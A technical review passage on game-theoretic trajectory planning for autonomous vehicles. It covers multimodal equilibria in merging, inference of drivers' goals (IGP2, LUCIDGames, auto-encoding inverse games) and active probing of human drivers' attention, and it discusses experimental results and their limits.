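The last step stays easy because an average of quadratic functions is quadratic. In the game above, MPOGames starts with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, so player 1 moves by (0.52 − 0.48) × 0.55 = 0.02 on average, close to the exact value of 0.03.

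Suppose the players return to 0 for a second round and player 2 keeps the same target. If player 2 moved by 0.3 in the first round, that move is 4.8 times as probable under the right-hand solution as under the left-hand one. The probability of the right-hand solution rises to 0.84, and player 1's average move in the second round is 0.37, so player 1 commits gradually as evidence accumulates.

In a simulated race, So, Stachowicz and Theodorou used MMELQGames to control a slower car in front of a faster one, which could try to pass on either side. The car in front blocked both attempts. With the ordinary iterative LQ game solver, it blocked only one. Because that solver started each new solution from the previous one, in the other case it kept predicting a pass on the original side even after the rear car had visibly turned towards the opposite side. While the side of the pass was uncertain,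 MMELQGames kept the car in the middle of the track, which happens to be a good place for blocking.

### Merging in simulation and with model cars

So and colleagues tested MPOGames on two cars merging into one lane, using the kinematic bicycle model and a three-second planning horizon. The costs covered the lane, the speed, the road edges and collisions. The game has two local equilibria, one for each order in which the cars can merge.

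The experiment compared MPOGames with two other planners. The first does no inference. It picks one order and assumes that the other driver has picked the same one. It did well when that was true, but when it was false, the cars either both went and collided or both yielded and stopped. The second infers the more likely order and follows it, much like the strategy alignment method of Peters and colleagues. Both this planner and MPOGames merged successfully.

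The most-likely-order planner and MPOGames behaved differently when So and colleagues disturbed the other car's controls to make its intention hard to read. The probability of each order hovered around one half. Each time it crossed that value, the most-likely-order planner switched plans, which made its driving jerky. MPOGames gave both plans almost equal weight throughout and drove smoothly.

How the probabilities were computed also mattered. A simpler rule tried by So and colleagues compares the other car's movements with each prediction and assumes a fixed amount of noise. It identified the right order, but the probability it gave that order fell near the merge point, where the two predicted paths look alike. The probabilities from the noisily optimal policies did not have this problem.

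They then used model cars at one-tenth scale and measured their positions with a motion-capture system. They ran ten trials of each combination of planners from the same starting positions. A trial succeeded if both cars reached the shared lane without colliding or stopping. The table gives the success rates, and combinations that differ only in which car used which planner appear once.

| First car's planner | Other car expects to yield | Other car expects to go first | Other car follows most likely order | Other car uses MPOGames |
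|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to yield | 0% | | | |
| Expects to go first | 100% | 20% | | |
| Follows most likely order | 100% | 100% | 100% | |
| MPOGames | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When both cars expected to yield, both stopped before the merge point. After a long delay, noise caused one of them to proceed. When both expected to go first, the two successful merges happened because hardware differences put one car well ahead.

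These trials are strong evidence that inferring the order helps. Averaging over both orders did not raise the success rate further, because the planner that followed only the most likely order also succeeded every time. The advantage of MPOGames was again smoother driving. When two cars each followed the most likely order, they alternated between accelerating and braking, because each reacted to slightly outdated information about the other. Two cars using MPOGames had the same delay but oscillated less.

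The last column also tests MPOGames' assumption that the other driver has settled on an order. When both cars used MPOGames, neither had settled on one, but they still merged successfully. This led So and colleagues to suggest that the assumption need not hold strictly. The evidence is limited, since it comes from ten trials with two cars and costs that both planners knew.

### Finding the modes

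Neither algorithm can assign a probability to an order that it has not found. For this example, So and colleagues started the solver from two hand-designed guesses, one for each order, and left the search for all equilibria of a general game to future work. MMELQGames searches from random starting points and is not guaranteed to find every mode.

Two orders are easy to list, but the number grows quickly with traffic. If four cars in one lane merge with four in another and nobody overtakes within a lane, there are 70 possible orders. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) solves a merging game with eight cars and notes that the collision constraints create many local minima. *MultiNash-PF* (2024) replaces random restarts with a more systematic search using a particle filter, which moves a set of samples towards good solutions. This search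 applies to potential games, in which one optimal control problem gives the equilibria for all players. The merging game in MPOGames is a potential game because the two cars' collision costs are symmetric. That symmetry could break if one driver worried about collisions much more than the other.

Even a complete list of equilibria is not enough to predict which one people will choose. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out that the choice depends on conventions and precedence as well as costs, and that a small change in cost weights can switch the predicted behaviour from yielding to aggressive merging. An observer who assumes a single equilibrium might therefore attribute a driver's yielding to a change in the weights when the driver was only following local custom. In MPOGames, the starting probabilities depend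 only on costs, so the planner has to infer any custom from scratch in each encounter.

A designer who controls all the agents can settle the choice in advance, but this isn't possible when a car meets a human driver. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes a method that steers agents towards the same equilibrium, and includes a case where autonomous vehicles could block each other. In a separate task with two robot arms, all 20 trials succeeded with this guidance, compared with 3 of 20 without it.

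The mixture corrects the number of peaks, but each peak is still a Gaussian from an LQ solution, which may describe a driver poorly near a hard limit such as a collision or the limit of tyre grip. The planner's own response has a single peak, which suits only games in which a middle course is a safe compromise.

### Planning as if the answer comes next

An exact planner would have to consider every way its beliefs might change later. MMELQGames and MPOGames avoid this by planning as if the driver will learn the true mode after one time step (a twentieth of a second in the merging simulation). The planner makes the same assumption again at the next step.

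A planner that assumes it will learn at the next step whether it must brake can wait too long. Suppose there is an even chance that it must brake for another car. Because later braking has to be harder, the cost of braking rises from 1 now to 1.5 after one step and 2.2 after two. The planner puts the expected cost of waiting at half of 1.5, or 0.75, so it waits. If it still doesn't know after one step, it compares 1.5 with half of 2.2, or 1.1, and waits again. If the answer always takes two steps to arrive, this policy has an expected cost of 1.1, compared with 1 for braking at once. The planner also has no reason to act in order to find out sooner, because it already expects to know at the next step.

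*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) allows for a longer delay. The planner estimates when the other agents' intentions will become clear. The car follows a single plan until then, with a separate branch for each possible intention afterward. In the braking example, a planner that put this moment two steps ahead would brake at once.

With several agents, however, one agent's intention may become clear before another's. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins et al., 2026) lets the plan branch at a different time for each agent. In 100 simulated encounters between three agents, the success rate was 94%, compared with 66% for plans with a single branching time. The method solves the branches in parallel, and the average planning time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per step. Within each round of planning, the branching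 times and the probabilities of the intentions are still fixed estimates, so the planner does not account for how its own actions could reveal the intentions sooner.

These planners also need a list of what the other agents might want. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) likewise plans for the average over possible intentions, and criticises methods that expect everyone to follow one equilibrium. MPOGames makes the stronger assumption that every driver's cost function is known, though So and colleagues suggest estimating the costs by inverse reinforcement learning. For a merge, that estimate would have to sum the likelihood of the recorded driving over both orders, whereas the method of Mehr and colleagues computes its equilibrium around only one order.

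## A road user whose goal is unknown

A car approaching an intersection may meet an oncoming driver who could go straight or turn left across its path. MPOGames could consider both outcomes of a merge only because the planner was given every driver's cost function. Here the driver's goal is unknown, and several methods infer it without taking the likelihood from an LQ approximation.

### Solving the game at a few chosen values

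*LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac’h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) estimates three numbers for each surrounding driver: the desired speed, the desired lateral position on the road, and the weight on keeping clear of other cars, which is low for an aggressive driver. The belief about these numbers is still Gaussian, but the likelihood comes from a game solver that handles nonlinear motion and hard limits, such as a minimum distance between cars.

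Le Cleac’h and colleagues use an unscented Kalman filter, which, unlike the extended Kalman filter in Li and colleagues' signalling games, needs no derivatives. It picks the mean μ of the belief and a few points spread symmetrically around it, and solves the game for each. If θᵢ are these points, xᵢ the next states that the solver predicts for them and wᵢ fixed weights, the filter calculates

x̄ = Σ wᵢxᵢ, P = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ + R, S = Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ,

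where R is the covariance of the measurement noise. When the observer sees the actual next state x, the mean moves to μ + SP⁻¹(x − x̄) and the covariance shrinks by SP⁻¹Sᵀ.

Suppose a driver is stuck behind a car travelling at 15 m/s, so the driver's speed is the desired speed or 15 m/s, whichever is lower. The observer's belief about the desired speed has a mean of 14 m/s and a standard deviation of 3 m/s, and the observer measures the driver's speed as 15 m/s with an error variance of 1. An extended Kalman filter uses the tangent at 14, which is the same as it would be with no car in front, and so moves the mean only to 14.9. An unscented filter with points at 8.8, 14 and 19.2 moves it to 15.8, and the exact posterior mean is 16.2. If the mean had started at 16, the tangent would have been flat, and no measurement would have changed the extended filter's estimate.

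With two other drivers, there are six unknowns and 13 points. Because the solver can work on all the points in parallel, the system updated 40 times a second for three cars and 10 times a second for four on a 16-core processor. In 50 simulated encounters lasting 12 seconds, the median error in the desired speed fell by a factor of 100 and the error in the desired lane by a factor of 20. The error in the clearance weight only halved. That weight has no effect while the cars are far apart, so it can't be inferred then, but it doesn't affect the predictions then either.

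The three-second predictions of the other cars' paths started about 4 metres off. After about one second, they were nearly as accurate as those of a planner that knew the true parameters. When the cars had to avoid an obstacle, the error was about half that of extending each car's motion in a straight line. For overtaking on a straight highway, the two methods had similar errors. The simulated drivers were players in the same kind of game, so these results do not show how well the model fits people.

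The planner also uses the spread of the belief. It draws ellipses around the paths already computed for the different points and keeps its own car out of them. In one example, the car slows down while the ellipses cover both the path where another driver cuts in and the path where that driver yields, and speeds up once the driver's behaviour has ruled out one of the two.

A Gaussian belief is a poor description of a driver who will either turn left or go straight, because its mean can lie between the two exits, which is not a place the driver would go. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest using a mixture of Gaussians instead. In *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026) write the costs and the cost-to-go as weighted sums of chosen functions. This gives a closed-form posterior without solving games during the update, but the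 posterior is still a single Gaussian.

### Comparing a drive with the best plan for each goal

A car at a junction has few enough possible goals to list. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) presents IGP2, a system whose list contains the visible ends of the roads the car could take and, in some situations, stopping to let someone in. IGP2 gives each listed goal a probability, so its posterior can have as many peaks as there are goals.

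For each goal G, the system compares two plans. One is the best plan from the place where the observer first saw the car, with reward r̂. The other follows the car's actual path up to now and continues from there as well as possible, with reward r̄. The likelihood is

L = exp(β(r̄ − r̂)),

where β sets how strictly drivers are assumed to follow the best plan. Suppose that β is 1 and a car slows down before a junction. If slowing down costs 2 units of reward for a driver going straight and 0.2 for one turning right, the likelihoods are 0.14 and 0.82. With equal priors, the probability of a right turn is 0.86.

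This is close to the noisily optimal agent, but it uses the single best plan in place of the integral over all alternatives. Like the Laplace approximation, it ignores other equally good routes, so it favours goals that a driver can reach in several ways.

To find the plans, the system searches over sequences of ready-made manoeuvres, such as following a lane to an exit, giving way and turning. It does not need linear dynamics, but it can only recognise behaviour that these manoeuvres can describe. It also does not model the interaction between drivers as a game. While planning for one driver, it assumes that all the others keep to their lanes at constant speed, and it does not check for collisions.

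The car then chooses its manoeuvres by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in simulation and concentrates on the promising ones. It runs 30 simulations per decision, and each one draws a goal and a path for every other car according to their probabilities. Albrecht and colleagues ran 100 variations of four traffic situations. The table gives average driving times in seconds for IGP2, for the same planner with constant-speed predictions, and for a planner that always waits for all oncoming priority traffic to pass.

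| Situation | IGP2 | Constant speed | Always waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead is about to leave the road | 5.97 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| Joining a road at a junction | 7.24 | 9.80 | 12.89 |
| Entering a roundabout | 8.54 | 10.49 | 10.90 |
| Merging into a queue | 10.83 | 12.83 | 16.78 |

At the junction, IGP2 inferred that a slowing car was going to turn and would have to wait for oncoming traffic, leaving a gap that IGP2 could use. A version that planned only for the most probable goal was even faster than the full system at the roundabout and in the queue. But when Albrecht and colleagues made the other car slow down and then suddenly accelerate straight on, that version collided in 2–3% of runs, while the full system had no collisions.

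Some of the same researchers later tested IGP2's goal recognition on recorded traffic at three German intersections and a roundabout (*GRIT*, Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021). It was less accurate than decision trees or a neural network trained on recordings from the same places, and it was the only method too slow for real time. In 1% to 10% of the samples, depending on the location, its search found no plan to the driver's true goal, so that goal got a probability of zero. According to Brewitt and colleagues, IGP2 also had less detailed priors than the decision trees.

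### When many goals fit equally well

A goal can also be any point on the map. In *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022) look for the single goal that makes the observed driving most probable. They improve a guess by gradient steps, which requires knowing how the game's solution changes when the goal changes slightly.

Their solver looks for an open-loop equilibrium, in which every player fixes a whole sequence of actions at once instead of a policy that reacts to the state. Such an equilibrium satisfies a set of equations F(s, θ) = 0, where θ is the goal and s contains all the players' trajectories, along with a multiplier for each constraint. A constraint such as the minimum distance enters as an equation only if the solution lies exactly at its limit. Differentiating the equations gives

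ds/dθ = −(∂F/∂s)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ,

much as one gets the derivative of P from the Riccati equation. This takes little extra work once the solver has found s. But the game has to be solved again after each gradient step, and for seven merging cars the method took 0.68 seconds per decision.

The larger problem is that the data may not favour any goal. Before reaching the intersection, an oncoming driver drives the same way whether they will turn left or go straight. If the likelihoods are 0.50 for turning and 0.51 for going straight, the maximum-likelihood estimate is that the driver will go straight, with no indication of doubt. Bayes' rule with equal priors gives going straight a probability of 50.5%. In simulations, the maximum-likelihood method kept placing the goal directly in front of the oncoming car, and in one run it corrected this too late to avoid a collision.

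### Training a network through the game solver

*Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024) reuses the differentiable solver to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into a few hidden numbers and reconstruct the data from them. The trained network produces samples from the posterior. The method no longer gives a formula for the posterior density, but a planner can work with samples.

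The hidden numbers z have no physical meaning, and their prior is a standard Gaussian. An encoder network turns an observation y, the recent positions and headings of the cars, into the mean and covariance of a Gaussian q(z | y). A decoder network d turns z into a goal. Each training step does the following:

1. Encode a recorded observation and draw a z from q(z | y).
2. Decode it into a goal d(z).
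3. Solve the game for that goal, and compare the resulting trajectories with the observation.
4. Pass the gradient back through the solver and adjust both networks.

The quantity to maximise, averaged over the recordings, is

E[log p(y | d(z))] − KL(q(z | y) ‖ N(0, I)).

The expectation E is over z drawn from q, and p(y | d(z)) is a Gaussian centred on the solver's trajectories. The expectation term is high when the decoded goals explain the driving. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The KL term keeps q close to the prior unless the observation justifies a more specific distribution.

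The solver uses the decoder's output as the coordinates of a goal, so the model can reconstruct the driving only if that goal is plausible, whereas an ordinary autoencoder could use any internal code that helps with the reconstruction. The training data therefore do not need labels with the drivers' true goals.

Inferring goals requires the solver only during training, when it turns goals back into trajectories for comparison with the observed ones. At run time, one small network maps the observation y to z, and another maps z to a goal. Drawing 1,000 samples takes about 7 milliseconds. The car still has to solve a game to plan its own path.

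The distribution over goals can have several peaks even though q is Gaussian, because the decoder is nonlinear. For example, if the hidden variable is a single number and the decoder maps negative values to "left" and positive ones to "straight", the standard Gaussian prior gives each goal a probability of one half. If the encoder returns a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the probability of going straight is 0.73. With a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is nearly 1.

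### Collisions at a simulated intersection

Liu and colleagues trained the networks on 560 simulated encounters, which they cut into 34,600 short observations. In each encounter, the oncoming driver's goal came from one of two clusters, left or straight, with equal probability. After 14 hours of training, they ran 1,500 test trials with the same distribution of goals.

The test compared five ways to choose the other car's goal for the planner. Two used the learned posterior, one using all of it and the other only its most probable goal. Two used maximum likelihood, one starting the search at random and the other from a sample of the learned prior. The last drew one goal from the learned prior and never updated it. A trial counted as a collision if the cars came closer than they ever did when the planner knew the true goal, so the collision rates include near misses.

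| Method | Driver turns left and goes first | Driver turns left but goes second |
|---|---|---|
| Whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random start | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, start from prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Fixed guess from prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

When the driver turned first, inferring the driver's goal from observations by maximum likelihood was hardly safer than a fixed guess. Starting the search from the learned prior made little difference, because the prior affected only the starting point. Planning for the most probable goal removed most of the collisions, so most of the safety gain came from combining the prior with the observations. The percentages in that column are consistent with 129 encounters per method. If so, the two posterior-based planners differed by one collision.

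Using the whole posterior helped more clearly when the cars arrived at almost the same time. The planner that used only the most probable goal sometimes accelerated at the same time as the other driver, and both then had to brake. The planner that used the whole posterior avoided this, but drove more cautiously than necessary in a few trials where the other driver went straight.

The comparison favours the Bayesian methods in one respect, because they had learned the exact mixture of goals used in the test and the maximum-likelihood methods could not use it. Liu and colleagues did not test a method that applies Bayes' rule to a list of two goals, as IGP2 does, so the results do not show how much the neural network adds to a good prior.

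### A driver stuck behind another car

In a simpler test of the posterior itself, two cars drove in a single lane and the observer had to infer the rear car's desired speed. The desired speeds clustered around 6 and 14 m/s. After training on 20,000 unlabelled observations, the network had learned a prior with both peaks, close to the true one. The posterior was narrow and centred on the right speed when the front car was faster, but wide, two-peaked and close to the prior when the front car held up the rear one.

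A wide posterior is right in that case, but it should not always have both peaks. Someone who follows a car at 10 m/s probably wants to go at least that fast, so the cluster around 6 m/s is very unlikely. Because there is only one unknown, Liu and colleagues could have calculated the exact posterior on a grid, but the prior is the only distribution they compared with its true version.

In another demonstration, the method inferred the goals of three drivers at one intersection about 150 times a second. The beliefs started wide and narrowed to the right goals, but the demonstration included no comparison with other methods.

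### Adding a camera

Before a car has moved much, its appearance may be a better clue to its goal than its path. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, therefore give the encoder a camera image as well. An existing vision network first reduces the image to 768 numbers. A second decoder learns to reconstruct these numbers from the same z that produces the goal, so training links what cars look like to where they go. This decoder is an ordinary network without a solver, because a game cannot predict features such as a car's colour.

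They trained on 700 encounters in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic images, and compared versions with and without the camera in 500 simulations each. In one test, every blue car turned left and every red car went straight, so the version with the camera could identify the other car's direction immediately from its colour. When the other driver turned first, this version's collision rate was 0.0%, compared with 1.57% without the camera. When the other driver went straight, it also steered much less than the version without the camera, because it did not have to prepare for a possible turn.

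In the other test, colour did not indicate where a vehicle would go, but a fifth of the vehicles were trucks, which could not turn left because of a height limit. Cars turned left half the time. Without the camera, the prior probability of going straight is 60%. Seeing a truck raises it to 100%, while seeing a car lowers it only to 50%. As expected, the camera mainly helped with trucks, where it again reduced unnecessary steering. For cars turning left, the collision rate was 0.58% with the camera and 1.73% without it. There were so few simulations that the differences in collision rates in both tests amount to two or three encounters, so the evidence is stronger for smoother driving than for greater safety.

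### What the learned posterior depends on

The camera tests also show how much the method relies on its training data. A network trained only on blue cars that turn left may confidently predict that a blue car going straight will turn left, until the car's movement provides enough evidence otherwise. A method that solves games while driving can try any goal, but the network learns from examples and may need new ones for a new kind of junction.

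The posterior is approximate even for familiar traffic. The training objective always falls short of log p(y), the log-probability of the observation under the model, by

KL(q(z | y) ‖ p(z | y)),

the divergence of the encoder's Gaussian from the true posterior over z. In the example with one hidden number, an observation that rules out a left turn cuts the true posterior off at zero, a shape no Gaussian can match. The same objective trains the decoder, so the error can distort the learned prior too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both networks end up biased in practice.

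Another limitation is that the solver finds only local equilibria and returns one for each goal. The posterior can therefore have only one peak for each goal, whereas the mixtures of LQ solutions can have a separate peak for each order in which the cars could go. If the cars go in an unexpected order, the network may infer the wrong goal.

In all these tests of the learned posterior, the other drivers chose their actions by solving games with the same form of cost function used to train the networks. Real drivers may have different cost functions, or may not play an equilibrium. Jain and colleagues suggest replacing the Nash equilibrium with the entropic cost equilibrium of Mehr and colleagues, in which drivers are only noisily optimal.

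## A car that acts in order to learn about another driver

On an open road, attentive and distracted drivers may both hold a steady speed, so a car that needs to move into their lane cannot tell them apart just by watching. If the car edges towards the lane, an attentive driver will probably react, while a distracted one may not. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that comes up with such actions itself.

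### Scoring a probe

The car keeps a probability b(φ) for each possible internal state φ of the driver, here attentive or distracted. To predict how the driver will respond to its plan, the car assumes that the driver knows the plan and chooses the best reply under a reward function that depends on φ. Sadigh and colleagues learned this function from simulator drives using Levine and Koltun's method, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. After observing the driver's actual response, the car updates b by Bayes' rule, treating the driver as noisily optimal.

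The car's reward at each step is

H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λr,

where H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ) is the entropy of the car's belief, r is the reward for the driving task, including collision avoidance, and λ is a weight that they chose experimentally. Entropy is zero when the car is certain and highest when it considers every φ equally likely, so the first two terms reward the car for becoming more certain.

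For example, a car might start with even odds that the other driver is attentive or distracted, which is an entropy of one bit. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver brake with probability 0.05, so it learns nothing. If it edges over, an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. Braking raises the probability that the driver is attentive to 0.82, and no braking lowers it to 0.11. The expected entropy afterwards is 0.60 bits, so the car expects to gain 0.40 bits of information by edging over.

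### Eight drivers in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues tested a car that could probe another driver in three situations, by nudging into the lane of a driver beside it, braking in front of a driver behind it, or inching into an intersection. With simulated drivers, the probing car's belief about the driver was more accurate in all three situations than the belief of a car that only watched. The watching car sometimes mistook one kind of driver for the other.

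They then recruited eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a phone in others. Averaged over the probing and watching cars, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car gave attentive drivers a higher probability of being attentive than the watching car did, and distracted drivers a lower one (p < 0.0001 for both). These p-values probably overstate the evidence. The test statistics were above 1,000, which is hard to explain with eight people unless the analysis counted successive moments of the same drive as separate observations.

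### Why an LQG planner never probes

An LQG agent cannot sharpen its belief by acting differently, and the filter's equations show why. If W is the covariance of the disturbances, V that of the measurement errors, and M the matrix that turns states into measurements, the Kalman filter updates the covariance Σ of the belief by

Γ = AΣₜAᵀ + W,
Σₜ₊₁ = Γ − ΓMᵀ(MΓMᵀ + V)⁻¹MΓ.

The action u moves the mean of the belief, but it appears in neither equation. In the one-dimensional example, the variance after each measurement settles at 0.618 whether the agent pushes hard or not at all. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its covariance, so in an LQG problem Sadigh and colleagues' information reward would be the same for every action, and adding it would not change the best one.

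Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, distinguished passive adaptation, which only reacts to what has been learned, from active adaptation. Active adaptation is possible when the control has a dual effect, meaning that it changes both the state and the uncertainty about it. They claimed that certainty equivalence, the property that the agent can act as if its best estimate were exact, holds if and only if this effect is absent. Derpich and Yüksel later gave a counterexample in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*. The LQG case does not depend on Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem, because the covariance equations show directly that the control does not affect the uncertainty.

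### Which unknowns make probing worthwhile

The same test applies to an observer who wants to learn about a person. If the unknown is a goal that shifts the person's mean action linearly, each observed action adds

GᵀS⁻¹G

to the precision of the observer's belief, where G is the derivative of the mean action with respect to the goal and S is the covariance of the action. Neither depends on the state in an LQ problem. That is why the posterior variance in the one-dimensional example is 1/3 after one action, wherever the point starts. A robot that moved the point somewhere else before watching would learn nothing extra.

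A cost weight is different because it multiplies the state. If the unknown is the weight q on distance, the mean action is −K(q)x, and the observer can measure K much better when x is large. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation is expected to determine an unknown, is about 0.10 + 0.15x² at q = 1. It is 0.10 at the target and 1.48 three units away, so one action seen from there gives about as much information as 15 seen at the target. A robot could therefore learn the weight faster by pushing the point away from the target, but moving it from the target to three units away would raise the person's expected cost by 1.618 × 3², or 14.6.

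In Sadigh and colleagues' model, the other driver's attention acts like a cost weight. Like the clearance weight in LUCIDGames, it has little visible effect on the driver's behavior when the cars are far apart, so the autonomous car has to move closer to learn it.

### Moving so that the hypotheses separate

An LQ model of a person can therefore support probing, as long as the unknown quantity interacts with something the robot controls. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) shows this for a leader and a follower. The follower sees the leader's planned trajectory and tracks a linear function of it, choosing noisily optimal actions under a quadratic cost. The leader has a short list of hypotheses about the follower's cost matrices and the function it tracks.

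Under hypothesis i, the follower's state at each time is Gaussian, with mean ξᵢ and covariance Λᵢ. As in the Kalman filter, the covariance does not depend on what the leader does. The means do, so the leader chooses its trajectory to make the sum over time of

(ξᵢ − ξⱼ)ᵀ(Λᵢ⁻¹ + Λⱼ⁻¹)(ξᵢ − ξⱼ)

as large as possible for the pair of hypotheses that is hardest to tell apart. The computer solves this as a sequence of convex problems, which in practice leads to a local optimum.

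In one simulation, a driving assistant suggested a trajectory to a driver who might drive at 85%, 100% or 115% of the suggested speed. A suggestion to stand still would reveal nothing about the driver's type. At a suggested 0.1 m/s, the slowest and fastest types differ by 3 cm/s, and doubling the suggested speed doubles this gap and quadruples its contribution to the sum. In another simulation, a rover followed one of three others, and a leader that controlled those three had to find out which. Here the unknown was the follower's goal, but the leader could move the candidate goals, so it sent the three rovers in different directions.

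Over 100 simulations of each game, the leader identified the right hypothesis faster with optimised trajectories than with random ones. The remaining error was orders of magnitude smaller in the pursuit game, but in the driving game the advantage was clear only after six seconds, partly because the road left little room to manoeuvre. Random trajectories are an easy baseline to beat, and the followers behaved exactly as the model assumed. The method leaves out nonlinear dynamics, collision avoidance and followers who deceive. Ward and colleagues do not report how long the optimisation takes.

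### Planning with uncertainty as part of the state

A second way to restore the dual effect is to let the quality of the measurements depend on the state, as in the light-dark task. *Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) does this for several agents at once. It treats the mean and covariance of the belief as one large state, which evolves according to the extended Kalman filter. The matrices in the covariance update depend on where the agents are, so actions that move them also change their future uncertainty. The iterative LQ method for games then works on this larger state as before.

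In one test, the first agent aimed only to save effort and to end with a precise estimate of the second agent's position. The second agent aimed to keep its speed and avoid collisions. The first agent moved towards the second and pushed it into a lit area, where measurements were better, even though the cost function had no term for the light.

They also simulated races between two cars on a track where measurements were precise in some zones. Each car kept a safety margin that grew with its uncertainty. A planner that predicted that its uncertainty would shrink in such a zone could plan to overtake there. It won 33% more races than a planner that assumed constant uncertainty, which had nearly ten times as many collisions.

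These agents sought information about positions, since everyone's cost functions were common knowledge. A planner could learn a preference in the same way by adding it to the state as an unknown constant, much as Li and colleagues' signalling planner includes the other players' estimates in its state.

The enlarged state requires a lot of computation. Two cars with four state variables each have 8 means and 36 variances and covariances, or 44 numbers in all, and four cars have 152. The computing time for each iteration grows with the seventh power of the number of agents, so doubling the number of agents makes each iteration take about 128 times as long. But with two agents, the solver converged in 0.11 seconds in the races and 0.37 seconds in the test with the light, and starting from the previous solution allowed 100 to 200 updates per second.

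In *Selective Negotiations for Scaling Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Vakil and Pierson cut computing time by 10% to 38% by treating less relevant agents as if they followed fixed paths. In a test with four cars, a planner that modelled only its nearest neighbour's reactions needed 21% less time per iteration, but it strayed about 8% further from its shortest path. The planner also can't probe the agents it simplifies, because it plans as if they will not react.

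### Paying for information only when it is useful

Sadigh and colleagues' car earns a reward for information whether or not the information is useful. For example, waiting behind another driver might carry a penalty of 3, while overtaking carries a penalty of 1 if the driver is attentive and 10 if not. If both types are equally likely, overtaking has an expected penalty of 5.5, so waiting is better. A probe that adds a penalty of 0.5 and reveals the driver's type reduces the expected total to 0.5 + (1 + 3)/2 = 2.5, so the car should probe first. If the road is about to widen and waiting carries a penalty of only 1, the same probe brings the total to 1.5, so the car should wait without probing. A car that earns a bonus of 1 per bit would probe in both cases.

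*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses information gain as a baseline and raises a related concern about it. A robot that maximises information gain may spend too long exploring states it is uncertain about, even if they are unlikely to reveal the person's goal.

Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, do without the bonus. They model the driver's action as a weighted sum of what a focused driver and a distracted driver would do, plus noise. The weights θ are unknown, and so is a discrete mode, such as which lane the driver prefers. The two typical actions come from the iterative LQ method for games, with a Gaussian around each from the Laplace approximation. If the noise covariance N is held at its value for a typical θ, the precision of the belief about θ becomes

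Σₜ₊₁⁻¹ = Σₜ⁻¹ + (BU)ᵀN⁻¹BU,

where the columns of U are the two typical actions and B describes the effect of the driver's actions on the motion. The paper's printed formula adds covariances instead of their inverses, which would make the car less certain after each observation.

U depends on what the car does, which produces the dual effect. Suppose the observer's prior variance for the "focused" weight is 5 and the noise variance is 1. While the car keeps to its lane, neither a focused nor a distracted driver would brake, so U is zero and the variance stays at 5. If the car edges over, and a focused driver would brake at 2 m/s² while a distracted one would not react, the precision rises from 0.2 to 4.2 and the variance falls to 0.24.

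To decide whether this is worth doing, the planner builds a tree of possible futures:

1. For the first few steps, branch over a small set of samples of the driver's weights, mode and noise.
2. Update the belief in every branch, so that the car's later actions can differ according to what it would have learned.
3. Stop branching, and extend each branch to the end of the planning horizon without further learning.
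4. Choose the actions that minimise the driving cost, averaged over the branches.

The car then probes only if the information lowers its later driving cost by more than the probe adds. Unlike MPOGames, which assumes that the car will learn the answer at the next step, this planner calculates how much each action would reveal.

Hu and Fisac compared it with four other planners in simulated overtaking and at an intersection, with 100 trials for each setting. The planner with an information bonus also had few collisions, but it did consistently worse on the driving objective. In one trial, a planner that followed the most likely equilibrium stayed behind the other car for the full 10 seconds because it never inferred that the driver would make room. The new planner overtook in 6 seconds. With its least cautious settings, its collision rate was still below 15%, which was low for this comparison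 but far too high for a real road. The simulated drivers came from the same kind of game model that the planner used.

Planning took 0.48 seconds per step with one driver and 4.03 seconds with two drivers and a pedestrian, although each step lasted only 0.2 seconds. A similar tree without learning took 0.18 and 1.37 seconds in the same two cases. Planning time grows exponentially with the number of people because more people mean more branches. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) explains that to probe a group, the robot must predict how people will respond to an action, then judge whether those responses would improve its estimate.

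### The danger to the driver being tested

A probe has to create a situation that an attentive driver would react to. A distracted driver doesn't react, so the car detects the distraction when it has already moved closer. Other drivers may be startled or annoyed. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people accept being probed, that a defensive driver might become aggressive in response, and that safe exploration is crucial.

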